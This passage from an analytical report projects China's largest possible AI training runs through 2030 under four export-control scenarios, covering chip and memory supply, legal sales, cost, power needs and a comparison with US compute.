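The 3% of Nvidia's output assumed for smuggling and rentals combined is roughly the share that ChinaTalk's estimate implies for smuggling alone in 2025, so it allows for some tightening since then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028, and the table holds output at the 2028 level afterward.

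The figures for legal sales come from McGuire, who considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. Nvidia sold far fewer in 2026, so the table starts a year later. From 2029 it gives China 9% of Nvidia's output, the share McGuire calculated for the first year.

In every scenario, other Chinese chipmakers produce a third as much as Huawei. Epoch AI expects them to take a quarter to a third of the HBM from CXMT, China's main memory maker.

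### Four scenarios

The starting stock is 1.8 million H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk's count for the mainland. The leaky scenario adds about a million rented abroad. All of these chips will be too old to count by the end of 2030. Every figure in the next table is calculated.

| Scenario | Stock in 2030 | Largest run in 2028 | Largest run in 2030 | 1e27 FLOP possible | 1e28 FLOP possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
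| Controls enforced, including remote access | 11 million | 6e26 | 1.4e27 | 2030 | after 2030 |
| Controls that leak | 22 million | 1.4e27 | 2.9e27 | 2028 | after 2030 |
| Better American chips allowed | 37 million | 1.6e27 | 4.7e27 | 2028 | after 2030 |
| Memory breakthrough, controls enforced | 28 million | 6e26 | 3.6e27 | 2029 | after 2030 |

The years refer to the end of each year and are probably early by some months, because new chips take time to install.

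Strict enforcement of export controls delays a Chinese training run of 1e27 FLOP by about two years compared with leaky controls. Much of the difference comes from growth in Nvidia's output. If smugglers and cloud companies supply China with a constant 3% of that output, they provide four times as much computing power in 2028 as in 2026.

A much larger leak is conceivable but unlikely. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply. Huawei's output that year would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, but the memory would cost more than $40 billion. Adding those chips to the leaky scenario would raise the largest possible run in 2028 from 1.4e27 to 2.7e27.

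Legal sales have the greatest effect, but they require Washington to relax its volume cap, Beijing to admit the chips, and Nvidia to resume shipping them. McGuire's version gives the same result as the table. If four Chinese companies split the H200s equally, each would have 1.9 million after two years. A company that trained a model on a third of its chips would reach 1.6e27 FLOP.

A breakthrough in memory increases the 2030 run by a factor of 2.6 but brings the 1e27 date forward by only a year, since most of the additional chips arrive in 2030. Those chips would also be better than today's. The enforced scenario's run would need only about 150,000 of Huawei's planned Ascend 980s, close to the number of 950DTs DeepSeek plans to install now.

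### How much of the limit developers might use

The same method gives a limit of 4e26 FLOP for the end of 2026 under enforced controls, about 16 times the highest estimate for K3. K3's developer, Moonshot, is a small company, and larger ones may have trained bigger models privately. But a forecast that assumes developers will suddenly use all the available chips would be too high.

Past growth in training compute gives a separate estimate. If the compute used in the largest Chinese run doubled every year, about DeepSeek's pace from V3 to V4, it would grow from K3's 2.4e25 FLOP in July 2026 to about 5e26 FLOP by the end of 2030. At the 2.9-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured for Chinese models through early 2025, it would reach 3e27 FLOP.

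The slower path stays below the limit in all four scenarios. The faster path passes the limit under enforced controls around 2030, when a chip shortage would clearly hold back the largest run. A reasonable guess for the largest run in 2030 under enforced controls is therefore between 5e26 and 1.4e27 FLOP.

### Published forecasts

Published forecasts mostly cover chip production or how far Chinese models will trail US models, so the useful step is to compare their inputs with those above.

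McGuire and Epoch AI disagree about how many chips Huawei will make. McGuire's aggressive case for 2027 is equivalent to 2 million H100s, while the estimate based on Chinese memory alone is about 350,000. The estimates differ because McGuire's case assumes that production scales up quickly, while Epoch AI limits it to the HBM that Chinese factories can supply. Using McGuire's aggressive figures for 2026 and 2027 in the enforced scenario would allow a run of 1e27 in 2029 instead of 2030.

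McGuire and Epoch AI also differ on Nvidia's output. McGuire's percentages imply that Nvidia will make roughly 150 million H100-equivalents in 2027, more than Epoch AI expects for 2028. Epoch AI made its forecast more recently, and notes reports that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems have slipped to 2028, possibly with less memory. A lower Nvidia forecast raises Huawei's projected share even if Huawei's forecast output stays the same.

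Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for that year. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its export controls and stops distillation, and American models lead by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese developers keep their access to American chips and models and trail by only a few months. The figures Anthropic cites for Huawei's share of Nvidia's computing power match McGuire's aggressive case, so they are probably not independent evidence.

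Anthropic also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China if it tightened the controls. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, an 11-fold gap produces a lag of about 11 months by the formula in the previous section. A 12-month lag requires a 15-fold gap, and a 24-month lag requires a 225-fold gap. Anthropic's longer lead must therefore depend on something besides chips, such as ending distillation or using AI to speed up research. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the policies it recommends. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about this competition as unquestionable.

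More optimistic forecasts for China depend on faster progress in memory. *Escape Velocity*, a report by the consultancy Futurum, describes China as one generation behind in HBM and says it has a chance to catch up in 2028. If the breakthrough scenario happened a year earlier, a run of 1e27 would be possible in 2028 and one of 3.7e27 in 2029. But Futurum also says CXMT is already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E, which other reports place at the sample stage.

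Blablová and Rahman expected in 2025 that China would remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two to three years but was less sure about later. The four scenarios also diverge over time, differing by a factor of less than three in 2028 and more than three in 2030.

### The American projection

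The same method gives a largest American run of about 3.5e28 FLOP in 2030, 7 to 25 times the Chinese limits. It assumes that 72% of Nvidia's output from 2026 to 2030 stays in the United States and that one run uses 5% of that, or about 13 million H100-equivalents. The estimate may be too low because it leaves out Google's chips. Extrapolating the growth of the largest data centers gives an impossible result, since at the seven-month doubling time Epoch AI measured, a single site would have more than 150 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. If AI hardware keeps becoming 40% more efficient each year, the 3.5e28 FLOP run would need about 2.7 gigawatts (GW) for its computing hardware, slightly more than the largest site now planned. In a 2024 scaling study, Epoch AI judged runs several times larger to be feasible by 2030.

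### Which input matters most

The table varies one input at a time in the enforced scenario, where the standard result is 1.4e27 FLOP. The share of the national stock used for one run has the widest range.

| Input | Range | Largest run in 2030 | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all chips in one run | 3 to 26% | 9e26 to 7.4e27 | 9 |
| Utilization, including failures | 8 to 34% | 4e26 to 1.6e27 | 4 |
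| Chips in use | 11 to 37 million | 1.4e27 to 4.7e27 | 3 |
| Time | 100 to 200 days | 1.4e27 to 2.8e27 | 2 |

The ranges for utilization and share come from the figures above or calculations based on them, the range for chips comes from the scenarios, and the range for time is an assumption. The 3% share matches DeepSeek's and ByteDance's sites. The 26% share is Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for a leading company that puts most of its chips into one run.

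Export controls mainly affect how many chips China has, but Beijing could change the size of the largest run more than Washington could, by concentrating chips in one project. A run using 26% of China's chip stock could reach 1e28 FLOP in 2029 if controls leak or sales are allowed, in 2030 after a memory breakthrough, and only after 2030 if controls are enforced.

Pooling chips would be difficult. Cunningham points out that Chinese chips from different makers use different software, number formats and communication systems, and there is little public evidence that anyone has trained one model across several makers' chips. A national project would have to rely almost entirely on Huawei's chips and take them from companies that need them to serve customers.

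A cluster for the enforced scenario's 1.4e27 run would also be expensive. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the Ulanqab campus comes to about $68,000 per H100-equivalent, including the buildings. At that price, the cluster would cost about $37 billion, though newer chips should be cheaper for the same computing power. That is about an eighth of the 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) or so that China plans to invest in a national AI computing network between 2026 and 2030, according to Raymond's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*. American cloud companies were already spending seven times as much on data centers as Chinese ones when McGuire wrote, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027.

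### Whether power becomes the limit in China

Power doesn't limit the training run in the base case. The Ulanqab campus already has 221 megawatts for computing hardware, enough to power about as many Ascend 910Cs as the number of 950DTs DeepSeek wants to install. DeepSeek's own site should eventually reach a gigawatt.

Data center buildings and power may be growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI projects that the Ulanqab campus will have 700 megawatts and 388,000 H100-equivalents by September 2027. Supplying that much computing power with 910Cs alone would take about 510,000 chips, nearly half of all the 910Cs that Huawei has made or is expected to make by the end of 2026. No single campus is likely to get that many, so part of Ulanqab may stay empty.

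By 2030 the largest run would need much more power. The Ulanqab campus uses 1.8 kilowatts of computing hardware per H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's Horinger site to use 2.5 once a building for Ascend 950s opens there. With cooling included, a reasonable estimate is about 3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The largest run would then draw about 1.6 GW in the enforced scenario and 4.2 GW after a memory breakthrough.

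Chinese chips will probably become more efficient, but perhaps slowly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to get most of its speed gains through 2028 by putting more silicon in each chip, because its manufacturing process will improve only a little. If efficiency doubled by 2030, the two runs would need 0.8 GW and 2.1 GW. Sites already planned are large enough for the smaller run. The larger run would need a site twice the size of DeepSeek's, which a developer with state support could probably build.

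Power could limit the total number of chips China can operate before it limits the size of any single training run. In the breakthrough scenario, Chinese factories would make about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would need 60 GW at today's efficiency or 30 GW if efficiency doubled. Raymond reports that China's entire data center capacity was about 40 GW in 2026, up from 32 GW at the end of 2025. China could supply the electricity, since 60 GW is less than the thermal capacity it added in 2025. But it would have to build and connect data centers several times faster than it does now, and some of the new chips would sit unused until there was data center space for them.

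In the enforced scenario, the chips made in 2030 would need 8 to 16 GW, one to two times what China recently added in a year. Chinese developers would therefore face a serious power shortage only if they first overcame the chip shortage, and even then the largest run would be the last to lose power if the government gave it priority.
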